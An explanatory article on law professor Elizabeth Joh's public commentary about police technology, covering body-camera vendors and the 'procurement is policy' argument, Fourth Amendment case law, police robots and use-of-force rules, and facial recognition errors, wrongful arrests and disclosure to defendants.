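# Elizabeth Joh's public commentary on facial recognition, police drones and robots

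## Who Elizabeth Joh is and the law behind the commentary

Elizabeth E. Joh is an American law professor who studies what the law lets police do and what changes when they get new technology. She holds the Martin Luther King Jr. chair at the University of California, Davis, School of Law. Since about 2010 she has also written for newspapers and magazines and talked to reporters, and much of this work concerns the cameras, software, drones and robots that American police departments buy. She often complains that departments tend to buy technology first and set rules for it later.

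Joh studied literature at Yale, earned a law degree and a doctorate at New York University, clerked for the federal appeals judge Stephen Reinhardt and joined the UC Davis faculty in 2003, according to Life of the Law's *Elizabeth Joh*, a profile from a legal podcast that had her on its advisory panel. Her first articles on policing were about private police, followed by work on DNA and undercover policing, according to the publication list in UC Davis School of Law's *Elizabeth E. Joh*. A 2006 article dealt with "abandoned" DNA, the genetic material that people leave on a coffee cup or in the rubbish, which police can collect and test without a warrant. By 2007 she was writing about technology and the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Her later commentary often returns to themes from this early work, especially private companies'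 involvement in policing and the information that people can't help leaving in public.

Several public bodies have asked for Joh's advice. She sat on the University of California's presidential working group on artificial intelligence in 2020–21, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed her to their study committee on facial recognition. She has also spoken to the justices of the Washington Supreme Court and to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Lords. She is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules of law. She is also an affiliate scholar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), according to EPIC's *Elizabeth Joh*. EPIC campaigns for privacy, which is probably relevant when weighing her views. Many more people probably know her from the constitutional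 law podcast she hosts with the broadcaster Roman Mars.

### How much each kind of source can show

Joh airs her views publicly in signed commentary, in remarks to reporters, and in testimony or committee work. These aren't equally strong evidence of what she thinks.

Joh chooses the claims and concessions in her signed commentary, meaning pieces published under her own name for general readers. Editors still have some say, and may choose the topic. Her best-known early piece on robots, for example, appeared in a New York Times forum whose editors asked several writers, "What Ethics Should Guide the Use of Robots in Policing?" Another of those writers was Chavis, who contributed *Technology Doesn't Change the Need for Legal Protection* (2016).

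Remarks quoted in the press are weaker evidence of Joh's views than her own writing. That same week in July 2016, reporters called her after Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot. Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions* reproduces what HuffPost printed, including her question about what "objectively reasonable" robotic force would look like. Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police Believed to Be First to Use Robot Lethally* quotes her asking whether "we want lethally armed police robots to become an ordinary part of policing". The quotations are accurate, but anyone who read only these would guess that she opposed what Dallas did, because they leave out a concession she made in her piece for the forum, *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*. There she allowed that an armed robot in a violent standoff "may make sense" and directed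 most of her doubts at robots on ordinary patrol.

Reporters choose which topics to ask Joh about and which of her remarks to quote, so it would be a mistake to infer a research programme from her press comments. In *Media*, Joh lists outlets whose journalists she has talked to, from The Intercept and Wired to the Hollywood Reporter and Bon Appétit. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Comments for N.Y. Times Essay on Role, Meaning of Masks*, a New York Times critic quoted her on the unmasking of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

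Testimony, such as Joh's on police drones, is closer to signed work because the witness writes the statement, though the committee sets the topic and the questions. The National Academies' report on facial recognition, however, is a joint text that a whole panel had to accept. It shows what Joh was willing to put her name to alongside engineers and other lawyers, but outsiders can't tell which sentences she wanted, which she only tolerated, and which she wanted but didn't get. Where the report and a signed piece differ, the signed piece is the better guide to her views.

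### The signed commentary, by date

These are the main signed pieces on police technology:

- 14 July 2016, New York Times: *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*
- 28 November 2016, Slate: *Five Lessons from the Rise of Bodycams*
- 13 December 2016, Slate: *Wrongful Arrest by Software*
- 5 April 2017, Slate: *Free Police Body Cameras Come With a Price*
- 13 June 2018, the Law and Political Economy blog: *Police Surveillance Machines: A Short History*
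- 24 September 2019, Slate: *The Rise of Networked Vigilante Surveillance*
- January 2020, Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals: *Increasing Automation in Policing*
- October 2021, Science: *The Corporate Shadow in Democratic Policing*
- about the turn of 2022–23, Slate: a piece on lethal police robots

Before 2016, most of Joh's newspaper writing about police technology was about DNA, and she returned to the subject in 2019 with pieces in Slate and the New York Times on police access to genetic data. The obvious cause of her burst of writing on machines is a dramatic rise in demand for them, which Joh (2018), in *Police Surveillance Machines*, dated to 2015.

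The law school's list includes nothing Joh signed in the Washington Post, so any words of hers there belong with her quoted remarks. The list also seems to stop around 2022, so it doesn't show whether she has signed much for general readers since. Bay Area Science (2023) advertised a public talk that December in which Joh proposed treating new police software as an experiment on the people who live under it, with possible harms to them and a benefit that is "typically unproven". She developed the talk into a 2025 essay, *Police Technology Experiments*, in the Columbia Law Review's online forum. A fellow scholar reviewed the essay for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend one another's work.

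### Searches, and what people show in public

Almost all of this commentary assumes some knowledge of constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge before a search, and the judge must find probable cause, a solid factual reason to expect evidence of a crime. If what the police do doesn't count as a "search", they need neither a warrant nor any suspicion. Since Katz v. United States in 1967, the usual test for a search has been whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

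The Fourth Amendment has given people in public little protection. In United States v. Knotts (1983), the Supreme Court held that police could follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper because drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy there. Under a related rule, the third-party doctrine, people generally lose protection for information they give to a company. Together, these rules leave much police technology outside the Fourth Amendment. A camera on a street corner or an officer's body camera on the pavement records what any passer-by could see. Facial recognition searches often start from such an image. The software compares a face with a database and returns likely matches for a person to judge.

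The Court has been retreating from the broadest version of this for over a decade. In United States v. Jones (2012), several justices suggested that months of GPS tracking might invade privacy even if tracking a short trip did not. The tracking in that case lasted about four weeks. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court held that police had violated the Amendment by tracking people through their phone companies' location records without a warrant. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that people do not give up all protection by going out in public.

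The Supreme Court decided Chatrie v. United States on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google look for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. They obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and about two hours of his location data. The Court held 6–3 that getting the data was a search. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) sets out the government's two main arguments. The government argued first that two hours of data is very little compared with the records in Carpenter. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that two hours can reveal deeply private things, and that the Amendment doesn't apply only when police go too far. The government also argued that Chatrie had opted in to Google's location feature. Kagan replied that people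 carry smartphones to use what is on them, so accepting an app's terms can't amount to giving up constitutional protection.

All the pieces in the list above predate Chatrie, so Joh's descriptions of the Constitution as weak protection against tracking need some updating. How much is unclear, because the case was about phone records and is harder to apply to street cameras. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor whom courts often cite on these questions, reads Chatrie as depending on what a technology can do, regardless of what police learned with it in the particular case. In Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges Posed*, Kerr applied that reading to the licence-plate cameras of Flock, a company whose customers can search large shared databases of where cars have been. One such camera resembles an officer watching the road, but a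 network of them is much more like the tracking in Carpenter.

Courts already disagree about whether police use of license plate cameras is a search. In autumn 2026, a federal court held that an Oklahoma officer had conducted a search requiring a warrant by entering a California license plate and retrieving about 50 records of the car's whereabouts. At about the same time, another court held that using the cameras is not a search. Kerr argues in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* that the only coherent rules are "always a search" and "never a search on public roads", because any line in between is awkward to apply. For instance, if the rule depended on the number of cameras in a town, police would buy one fewer to avoid needing a warrant.

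Even a clear win in court can have a limited effect. Prosecutors normally can't use evidence from an illegal search, but there is an exception when police relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority's opinion would affect Chatrie's own case, and the UNC School of Government thinks he is probably right. The ruling's practical effect is on the warrants police must seek from now on. Suppressing evidence also doesn't help people whom police watched but never charged.

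### When police may use force

The Fourth Amendment also governs police force, because shooting someone or holding them down "seizes" them. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), a Memphis officer had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old who was running from a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop someone fleeing unless they have probable cause to believe the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. Graham v. Connor (1989) set the general test, which is whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the same force, given the seriousness of the crime, the immediacy of the threat, and whether the person was resisting or running away. The officer's private motives don't matter, and judges must allow for decisions made in seconds. In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Court added that judges must consider the whole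 sequence of events, not only the moment of danger.

Joh's worry about robots starts from the kind of situation these cases describe. She told HuffPost in 2016 that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats", as quoted by Stanford CIS. Courts give police much of their leeway because officers often act in fear and in a hurry, but an operator at a distant screen has less to fear and may be less rushed. Robotic force can still be lawful under Garner, which covers threats to other people as well as to the officer, so police may target a gunman who is still shooting at a crowd however far away they are. The harder cases are those where a machine has gone in place of an officer who would have been the only person in danger.

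### Thousands of separate buyers

Where the Constitution sets no rule, someone still has to decide which machines police may have and how they may use them. In most countries, a ministry might decide. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, most of them local, and each handles its own procurement, meaning it chooses and buys its own equipment and software. The rules therefore differ from town to town, and in many towns no one decides anything about the machines beyond whether to buy them.

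Los Angeles and New York handled the acquisition of similar robot dogs very differently. The Los Angeles city council debated for months before it approved the donation of one, worth nearly $280,000, in May 2023. That spring, New York's police department announced that it would deploy two from the same maker and pay for them with asset forfeiture funds, which come from property the authorities have seized. Undark (2023), which reported both cases, found no public count of how many robots American police have.

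Some states have set their own rules. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from their local governing body to acquire or use military equipment, according to *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022) from the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a policing research and membership organisation. But state rules depend on local police following them. The Nation reported that California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, alleging that its police kept sharing surveillance data with agencies in other states despite repeated warnings.

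Shared databases further weaken the patchwork of rules. A town can adopt strict limits on its own officers, but if it joins a national network, officers who answer to someone else can search its cameras. Sometimes the only real control is the choice of company that sells the system. Stanford University had 19 Flock cameras on campus, and after a dispute it moved to a different company with what Kerr calls a narrower service. The switch changed the privacy of everyone who drives onto the campus.

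Reformers disagree about which level of government should fix this. Crump (2021), in *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*, wanted to keep the decision local. Congress would require any surveillance tool bought with federal funds to have a written use policy and public approval from local elected representatives. In her *Science* article of the same year, Joh recommended state and national legislation, according to UC Davis' *Facial Recognition, Cameras, Other Tools Police Use Raise Questions About Accountability*, because the companies that sell these tools make millions of dollars from them and are largely shielded from public scrutiny. Town councils usually negotiate with these companies on their own.

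## Body cameras and the companies that sell them

Joh's main example of how these purchases go wrong is the body camera, a small video camera worn on an officer's chest or glasses. American police rushed to buy them. In August 2014 an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, and when a grand jury declined to charge the officer, Brown's family called for a camera on every officer in the country. The Justice Department offered $20 million in grants the next year. By then almost 95 percent of large city and county forces had cameras or planned to get them, according to a survey cited in Joh's *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017), a law review essay that gives the argument of her shorter pieces in more detail.

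### "Procurement is policy"

The slogan comes from Joh's *Free Police Body Cameras Come With a Price*, the Slate piece of April 2017. The argument behind it has a few steps:

1. A camera's design determines when it records, who can switch it off and where the footage goes.
2. The vendor, meaning the company that sells the camera, chooses the design.
3. One vendor dominates the market, so a department that dislikes the design can't easily shop elsewhere.
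4. Departments tend to buy before they have written rules of their own.
5. So a private company ends up deciding things that elected bodies should decide.

The police shooting of Keith Scott in Charlotte, North Carolina, in September 2016 shows how much a body camera's design can matter. Charlotte required uniformed officers to switch on their cameras before any investigative contact with a civilian. The one officer at the scene with a camera switched it on about 45 seconds after arriving. Like many body cameras, it filmed constantly into a buffer and saved the previous thirty seconds when the officer pressed record. The buffer had no sound, so the video couldn't confirm what the officers had said to Scott before one of them shot him. A different camera might have saved the sound, started by itself when the patrol car's lights came on, or let a supervisor start it remotely. Joh calls this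 as much a design problem as a human error. That seems fair, though the officer also broke his department's rule, and the buffer would have mattered much less if he had followed it.

Taser International had about three-quarters of the American body camera business, according to a July 2016 New York Times article that Joh cited. Taser made the stun guns that most police carry, and it claimed relationships with 17,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. It used those relationships in Richmond, Virginia, where a Taser representative pointed police officials to an exemption from competitive bidding for goods that only one source can supply. In December 2015 the department signed a $2.4 million contract without taking bids.

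The companies became more important to Joh's argument over time. *Five Lessons From the Rise of Bodycams*, from November 2016, opens by advising the police and the public not to rush into the next technology before they know how officers will use it. Five months later, her argument centred on the vendor. In her 2018 post on surveillance machines, Joh went further and wrote that buying the cameras "was itself policymaking".

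Joh's October 2021 article for Science, *The Corporate Shadow in Democratic Policing*, is about police technology in general and returns to a complaint about secrecy that she made at length in her 2017 law review essay. Both use the example of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. A town may be unable to find out how often the system is wrong, because the company claims to own the data as well as the software, and public records laws don't reach private companies. Techdirt's *Private Tech Companies Are Making Law Enforcement's Opacity Problem Even Worse* quotes the passage and replies that local governments can forbid their police to buy from vendors who won't allow public scrutiny. Local governments can do this, but it works much better when there is another vendor to buy from.

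### The free year

On 5 April 2017 Taser renamed itself Axon and offered every police department in the country free body cameras for a year, with software, storage and training included. The same day, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights released *Civil and Human Rights Groups and Technology Experts Urge Caution* (2017), and Slate published Joh's piece.

According to Joh, Axon could give away cameras because it made its money from yearly subscriptions to Evidence.com, the service that stores the footage and lets police search and manage it. In her law review essay, she used Birmingham, Alabama, as an example. In 2015 the city bought cameras for about $180,000, roughly a fifth of its $889,000 five-year contract, which also covered storage and data management. A department that took the free year could send everything back at the end, but by then it would have a year of evidence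 on Axon's servers and officers used to Axon's software. Joh called this arrangement a platform, meaning a linked set of devices, storage and software that customers pay for by subscription.

Stroud, in *The truth about those 'free' police body cameras*, went through Axon's existing contracts and found that the company had often given cameras away before the offer. Fort Worth got 400 free cameras and Albuquerque got 525. Hickory, North Carolina, got 90, with the list price of $499.95 each waived. Axon had also heavily discounted the storage, and most of the profit came from annual licences to use Evidence.com. These findings make the giveaway look like a marketing exercise, but they support Joh's account of how the company makes money. The company's own filings support it too. MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, reported that Axon's contracts with recurring payments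 for Evidence.com products were worth just over $56 million at the end of 2016 and almost $160 million two years later. The free year doesn't explain all of that increase, since the business was already growing fast.

The three-quarters figure is a decade old, and the companies now compete over platforms rather than cameras. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cite an estimate that 82 percent of American police agencies use body cameras. They describe three companies trying to manage most of a department's data: Axon, Motorola Solutions and Flock, the licence plate camera company. Axon and Flock cooperated until they fell out in early 2025, and they now sell many of the same products and services, including plate readers, drones, emergency call services and "real time crime centers".

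Joh predicted much of this. In her 2018 post, she said Axon was in the "police platform business" and would add software that writes police reports, which it now sells. But her picture of a single dominant vendor needs some revision. Three large rivals should give departments more bargaining power when they first choose a platform, but probably less afterwards, since changing vendors would mean moving much more than video. The subscription model also gives vendors power that the word "procurement" doesn't cover. As Stanley and Yu point out, a company that runs its products through the cloud can disable a camera after the sale if the customer stops paying, or block outsiders from testing it.

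### How much choice departments have

The obvious reply to Joh is that police departments can and do write their own rules. NACDL (2019), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, cites a review of major departments' policies in which more than 75 percent let officers watch their own footage freely. An officer who sees the video before writing a report can make the two agree. Vendors didn't force departments to allow this. Upturn's *Body Cameras Are Only as Effective as the Policies That Govern Them* describes a scorecard of camera policies in 75 large cities, which found a nationwide failure to protect civil rights. If departments write bad rules when they are free to write good ones, Axon isn't mainly responsible.

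Joh partly concedes this. She writes in her essay that accountability comes from the policies behind a technology, not the technology itself, and that a dominant vendor's design becomes the de facto policy when police and lawmakers are slow to make their own. This claim is narrower than "procurement is policy" and much easier to defend, since a vendor's choices matter most where the department hasn't made its own.

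Settings are a harder case because a careful buyer in 2015 and 2016 had options. Some cameras could record secretly, one streamed live to the station, and Taser itself sold one that started when an officer switched on a stun gun. But in a 2015 survey of seventy large agencies, a common complaint was that technical decisions were driven by the choice of vendor rather than by the agencies' own requirements. Joh reads this as a sign of vendor power, but it could equally mean that the agencies never worked out their requirements. According to Biometric Update's *Questions about AI police surveillance stretch down the supply chain*, which summarises the Science article, buyers can ask for features but companies respond more to their competitors and revenue targets.

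Ted Davis, who ran a rival camera company, told Stroud that most larger departments wouldn't fall for the free year because they compare the total cost over five years or more. Some police were also wary. Brandon del Pozo, the police chief of Burlington, Vermont, published an article that May titled *There is no such thing as a free body camera*. New York, the biggest buyer, had chosen a smaller company called Vievu in 2016, partly on cost, and it turned down Axon's free cameras.

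In 2018 Axon bought Vievu. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, tried to undo the merger. Thomas Joo, Joh's colleague and co-author on *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* (2021), told WhoWhatWhy that Axon might well win despite having a near-monopoly. The commission dropped the case in 2023, after the Supreme Court let Axon challenge the agency's structure in federal court.

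Philadelphia had a similar experience. It was still testing cameras from several makers when Axon acquired the company that stored the city's footage and closed the system to other brands. Replacing the storage was too expensive, according to WHYY's *Philly reaches $12.5M deal with Taser maker for police body cameras*, and a city official called Axon's move "very calculating". These two cases are better evidence for Joh than the free year is, because New York and Philadelphia were large, experienced buyers that did shop around, and Axon bought the alternative.

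### From watching police to watching the public

A body camera points away from the officer wearing it, so it films whoever the officer has stopped and anyone else who is there. In the first of her five lessons, Joh warned that any technology for collecting, storing and reusing information on a large scale can easily become a tool of police surveillance, even if it starts as a tool of transparency. The risk depends largely on how long the police keep the footage and who can see it, and few places had settled these questions by 2016. Without rules, she wrote, the cameras were becoming "all-purpose surveillance tools", a line quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Publishes Essay on Surveillance Technology in Slate*.

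In February 2017 Taser bought two companies that used AI to analyse stored video. Once software can search old footage for an object or a person, most famously by matching faces, a department has a reason to keep recordings that it would otherwise delete. In her 2018 post, Joh adds that the burden will fall unevenly, because officers wear the cameras and have long spent more of their time in poor, Black and brown neighbourhoods. She also suggests that officers who know they are on camera may enforce minor laws they would otherwise have ignored. This is plausible, but she gives no data for it in the post.

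Police departments' use of the footage mostly supports Joh's view. *Body Cameras, Big Data, and Police Accountability* found that departments keep recordings for prosecutions but often overlook footage that might be useful for oversight, and that some departments' own rules limit its use in evaluating or disciplining officers. The same archive could be used to monitor the police. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, written for the free-market think tank R Street, Seacrest and Snider (2025) say that software can search hundreds of hours of video in seconds, and that early pilots suggest it can flag possible misconduct by officers as long as people supervise it. They argue that the line between security and surveillance depends on policy, not technology. Joh would probably agree, and add that the policies so far have mostly favoured the police.

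In September 2019 Joh extended the worry to private citizens. *The Rise of Networked Vigilante Surveillance* is mainly about Flock, then a young company selling licence plate readers to neighbourhoods, but it also covers home cameras such as Amazon's Ring doorbells. A few residents could sign a two-year contract with Flock and start logging every car that passed, whether or not their neighbours agreed. Someone could use the log to track a spouse or count a neighbour's visitors. Flock's head of marketing said that misuse would be a breach of contract, which Joh thought was hardly accountability. Her biggest fear was vigilantism. She recalled Trayvon Martin, the Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer killed in Florida in 2012, and asked what would happen when a network of cameras alerted residents to a particular car.

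There is some evidence for the mood she described. The Markup's *The Downside to Surveilling Your Neighbors* (2021) found that people on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, responded to reports of theft by talking about an AK-47 and about firing outside to scare the thieves. But some of these threats are surely bluster, and they don't show that cameras led anyone to attack a suspect.

The sharing of private camera footage with police is better documented. *Surveillance Deputies* reports that more than 2,000 departments receive content from Ring cameras, some of it through subpoenas and warrants. *Police Tech*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology, defends this sharing. It says that residents usually decide whether to hand over a video, and that the sheriff in Rutherford County, Tennessee,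 had used such footage in two homicide cases. Consent protects the doorbell's owner but doesn't help the people walking past, who were the ones Joh was worried about.

### Whether cameras change police conduct

The evidence that body cameras make the police behave better is mixed. The Spectator's *Welcome to body-camera democracy* reports an estimate from the University of Chicago's Crime Lab and the Council on Criminal Justice that cameras reduced complaints against police by 17 percent and physical encounters by 10 percent. But in a large trial in Washington, DC, published in 2017, the city gave cameras to more than a thousand officers and left more than a thousand without, and the researchers found no detectable difference in use of force or complaints. An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted by beSpacific, cites the trial as a sign that being filmed doesn't discipline the police.

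The Washington trial is strong evidence about Washington but weaker evidence about other places, because departments have different rules and start from different levels of misconduct, and officers without cameras often work beside officers who have them. An average improvement of 10 percent could include some cities with no improvement. Critics also point out, as in The Flaw's *Police Brutality as a Moneymaker*, that police killings kept rising after 2020 despite the cameras. That is a poor test of the cameras, because nobody knows how many people the police would have killed without them. Joh's 2016 verdict that cameras had only partly fulfilled their promise still seems about right.

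ITIF draws a more optimistic lesson from this kind of uncertainty. It wants the Justice Department, the states and the police to speed up testing and deployment while they write the rules, because during a delay crimes go unsolved and people die whom a faster response might have saved. It accuses many critics of offering little except bans, which doesn't describe Joh very well. Like her, ITIF wants independent testing, pilot studies and state transparency laws. They disagree about whether the rules have to come before the purchases, as Joh thinks, or can be written at the same time.

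The evidence on body cameras supports Joh. Federal grants required departments to address privacy but didn't specify how, and many departments bought cameras without clear guidelines. Pilot programs don't fully solve the problem either. Lipton noted in 2026 that in many places police can try technology for free without the outside approval a purchase would need, so the public may never hear about the trial.

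### What Joh asked for

Joh's most basic request, made in the list of five lessons, is not to adopt the technology first and work out the rules later. The 2017 essay describes how a city might set the rules first. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2013 that made city departments get approval before buying surveillance equipment. Santa Clara County, California, followed in 2016 and added an annual report on how the police had used each tool. Oakland set up a privacy commission, which proposed in 2017 to void nondisclosure agreements in the city's surveillance contracts. Joh also wanted people to keep filing public records requests, which had exposed secret contracts for devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones.

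In her 2018 post, Joh objects that most states do not presume body camera footage to be a public record. She ends by asking for systems of buying and use that put "democratic, not private, control" first. By 2021 she was also asking for state and national laws.

A council vote before purchase does little about what a vendor can see afterwards. In Dunwoody, Georgia, records obtained by a resident indicated that Flock employees were regularly watching live video from the company's cameras, including those in the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. Stanley and Yu support council approval too, but they also want antitrust enforcement and a technical fix, in which police would encrypt footage at the station and keep the only keys, so the company couldn't open the files it stored. Because the company couldn't search or analyse the video on its own servers, departments would have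 to run that software themselves. Most are badly equipped to handle technology in-house, as Joh noted in 2018, and that is much of the reason they bought a platform.

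## Facial recognition and other AI tools

American police mainly use facial recognition after a crime, to identify someone in a picture. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), written by a committee that included Joh, gives the example of a photo of someone running from a robbery. Police compare the photo with a database of mugshots, the software picks out one person as a likely match, and officers go to question that person.

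### From the picture to the arrest

A facial recognition search goes roughly like this:

1. An investigator chooses a picture of the unknown person, known as the probe image. It is often a frame from a security camera.
2. The software converts the face into a template, a numerical description of its features.
3. The software compares that template with the template of everyone in a database, known as the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score.
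4. The investigator gets back a list of candidates, often only those who score above a set threshold.
5. Someone looks at the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the picture.
6. Detectives look for other evidence and make an arrest if they find enough.

The software can miss the right person (a false negative) or give a high score to the wrong one (a false positive). The known false arrests have typically started with a false positive. A department can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for.

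Bigger databases also produce more false positives. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 12 million people would turn up about 12 false matches, whether or not the robber is in the database. Some algorithms adjust their scores to offset this.

Police can't tell from the best-known accuracy figures how much to trust a match. According to the National Academies, the best algorithms find the right entry in a government database of 12 million people in 99.9 percent of searches, if the probe image is clear enough. That figure measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. If a robber has never had a mugshot taken, every face the software returns from a mugshot database belongs to someone else.

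People control the rest of the process. An investigator can run a search on a dark, blurry frame, an analyst can pick the wrong candidate, and a detective can arrest someone on the match alone. Joh made this point to Politico in January 2024, saying that the technology also brings in the problems of human decision-making. The article, titled "Washington takes aim at facial recognition" according to the New York privacy group S.T.O.P. (2024), appeared on the day that a group of Democratic senators asked the Justice Department to examine police use of facial recognition. Their letter followed widespread news coverage of the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man. The senators warned that federal money for inaccurate software might break civil rights law (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, *Senator Markey Joins Senators Reverend Warnock, Durbin, Raise Concerns About Facial Recognition*, 2024).

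A year later the Washington Post published strong evidence for Joh's point. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Some officers had used the software as a shortcut and arrested people without other evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. Better software would produce fewer wrong matches but wouldn't make anyone check them. It might make officers less careful, since they would have more reason to trust it.

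### The National Academies report

The Department of Homeland Security asked for the study in 2021, and the FBI later joined as a sponsor. They wanted to know what facial recognition can do, how people use it and how governments should control it. The committee had fourteen members, including a Washington, DC police official and a scientist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests the algorithms. Joh was an ordinary member, although UC Davis School of Law's *Politico Quotes Professor Joh on Police Use of Facial Recognition Tools* calls her a co-chair. The co-chairs were Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and Jennifer Mnookin, the chancellor of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

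The committee found that accuracy had improved dramatically in a decade but still varied between groups of people. Some algorithms miss women, Africans and African Americans up to three times as often as they miss white people. This gap nearly disappears with the best software and good pictures, which police often don't have.

False positives are harder to eliminate. Even with excellent pictures, software designed in Western countries wrongly matches women, older people and people of African, East Asian and South Asian descent more often than others, though the rates are low in absolute terms. Some Chinese algorithms have their lowest false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data causes the disparity, in which case developers can probably fix much of it.

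The committee knew of at least six wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, and all six people were Black. No one had comprehensive figures on how often police use the technology or how many wrongful arrests follow, so the six cases can't give an error rate. They also don't show how much of the problem comes from the software. Many police galleries consist of mugshots, so even if the software worked equally well on every face, people from heavily policed neighbourhoods would still be more likely to be in the galleries and to come up as a false match.

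All the members agreed on the recommendations. They wanted the Justice Department and Homeland Security to set up a working group to write standards for police, and they asked the president to consider an executive order and Congress to consider legislation. Their most practical idea was to attach conditions to federal grants, which could reach many local police agencies without a new law for each state. The co-chairs' briefing, Felten and Mnookin's *Facial Recognition Technology*, lists the conditions. Among other things, a department that takes the money would have to:

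- set minimum standards for the quality of images
- treat a match as only one part of the basis for an arrest
- tell suspects, their lawyers and judges what role the software played
- publish regular figures on arrests that involved a match, and report any mistaken ones
- have enough staff and money to run the system properly

The last condition would probably rule out many small departments. The committee added that state and local agencies should follow these standards even if they take no federal money.

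The members also agreed that governments should probably prohibit some uses altogether, but they couldn't agree on which. Joh's name on the report is therefore little evidence of which uses she would prohibit. Blatt (2024) reported in *Advances in Facial Recognition Technology Have Outpaced Laws, Regulations* that Mnookin said a government that sets no rules would be leaving the decisions to companies and the market. Her remark is close to Joh's complaint that "procurement is policy", but it doesn't show that the committee adopted Joh's argument.

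### What defendants find out

Joh had asked for transparency before the report came out. In 2021 she said that people subject to these tools deserve to know how police use them, what flaws they might have and whether they are worth using at all. She accepted that companies have a fair interest in protecting their inventions, but said this couldn't become "an all-purpose shield against public accountability", according to UC Davis. She also worried that a software flaw could cast doubt on how police had identified a defendant.

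A defendant can't raise that doubt without knowing about the search. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records from police departments in 15 states on more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years in which police had used facial recognition. Police had routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. Some reports referred to them only in vague phrases such as "utilization of investigative databases", and some departments encouraged officers to conceal or play down their use of the software.

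Miami's police had run 2,500 facial recognition searches, which led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about seven percent of the people arrested learned that the technology had played a part, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. An assistant chief said the department was changing its policy to require disclosure in every case.

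These records come only from departments that agreed to release them, and the other departments may well be worse. The records strongly support Joh on secrecy, but they don't show that most of the matches were wrong, since guilty defendants may also not have been told that police used facial recognition.

The law has changed slowly since then. Prosecutors must already hand over evidence that would help the defence, under a rule from Brady v. Maryland (1963), but courts disagree about whether the rule covers facial recognition searches. About a dozen states have laws that set specific conditions for police use of the technology, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Maryland's law, passed in 2024, requires police to tell defendants when a search produced a lead that officers acted on.

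The federal government has mostly offered advice. Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released* describes a January 2025 document that calls for clear legal authority and strict oversight. Mistakes have continued. In a case newspapers covered in 2026, a woman named Lipps spent about five months in jail after a false match, despite evidence that police had the wrong person.

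### A ban, a warrant or disclosure

A ban on police use would stop these false arrests, but police would lose some leads they couldn't get in other ways. S.T.O.P. wants a ban because it thinks the technology is too biased to fix. In 2023 Representative Pramila Jayapal, Senator Edward Markey and others reintroduced a bill that would stop government use of facial recognition (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation*, 2023). The National Academies committee called an outright ban on every use, including unlocking a phone, "implausible". It didn't specifically consider the case for banning only police use, though its grant conditions assume that police will keep using the software.

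A warrant rule would let police keep using facial recognition in serious cases. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, also from 2023, would have required a judge to find probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony before police could search, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers introduce bill to limit law enforcement's facial recognition use* (2023). Police could meet that test without knowing the person's name, since a video of a shooting is good evidence against the man holding the gun. The rule would bar searches for shoplifters, or for people who merely attended a protest. But it would do little about false matches, because the judge approves the search before anyone has seen the results. Congress passed neither bill.

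Disclosure is the weakest of these limits, because police could still search for anyone they liked. It would also have come too late to keep Lipps out of jail. But it would let defence lawyers ask how good the picture was, who else was on the list and what other evidence the detectives had. Without those questions, courts would seldom learn that police had broken a stricter rule. Some police also support disclosure. In 2021 a group representing the police chiefs of the largest North American cities recommended telling the defence about searches, according to Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance*.

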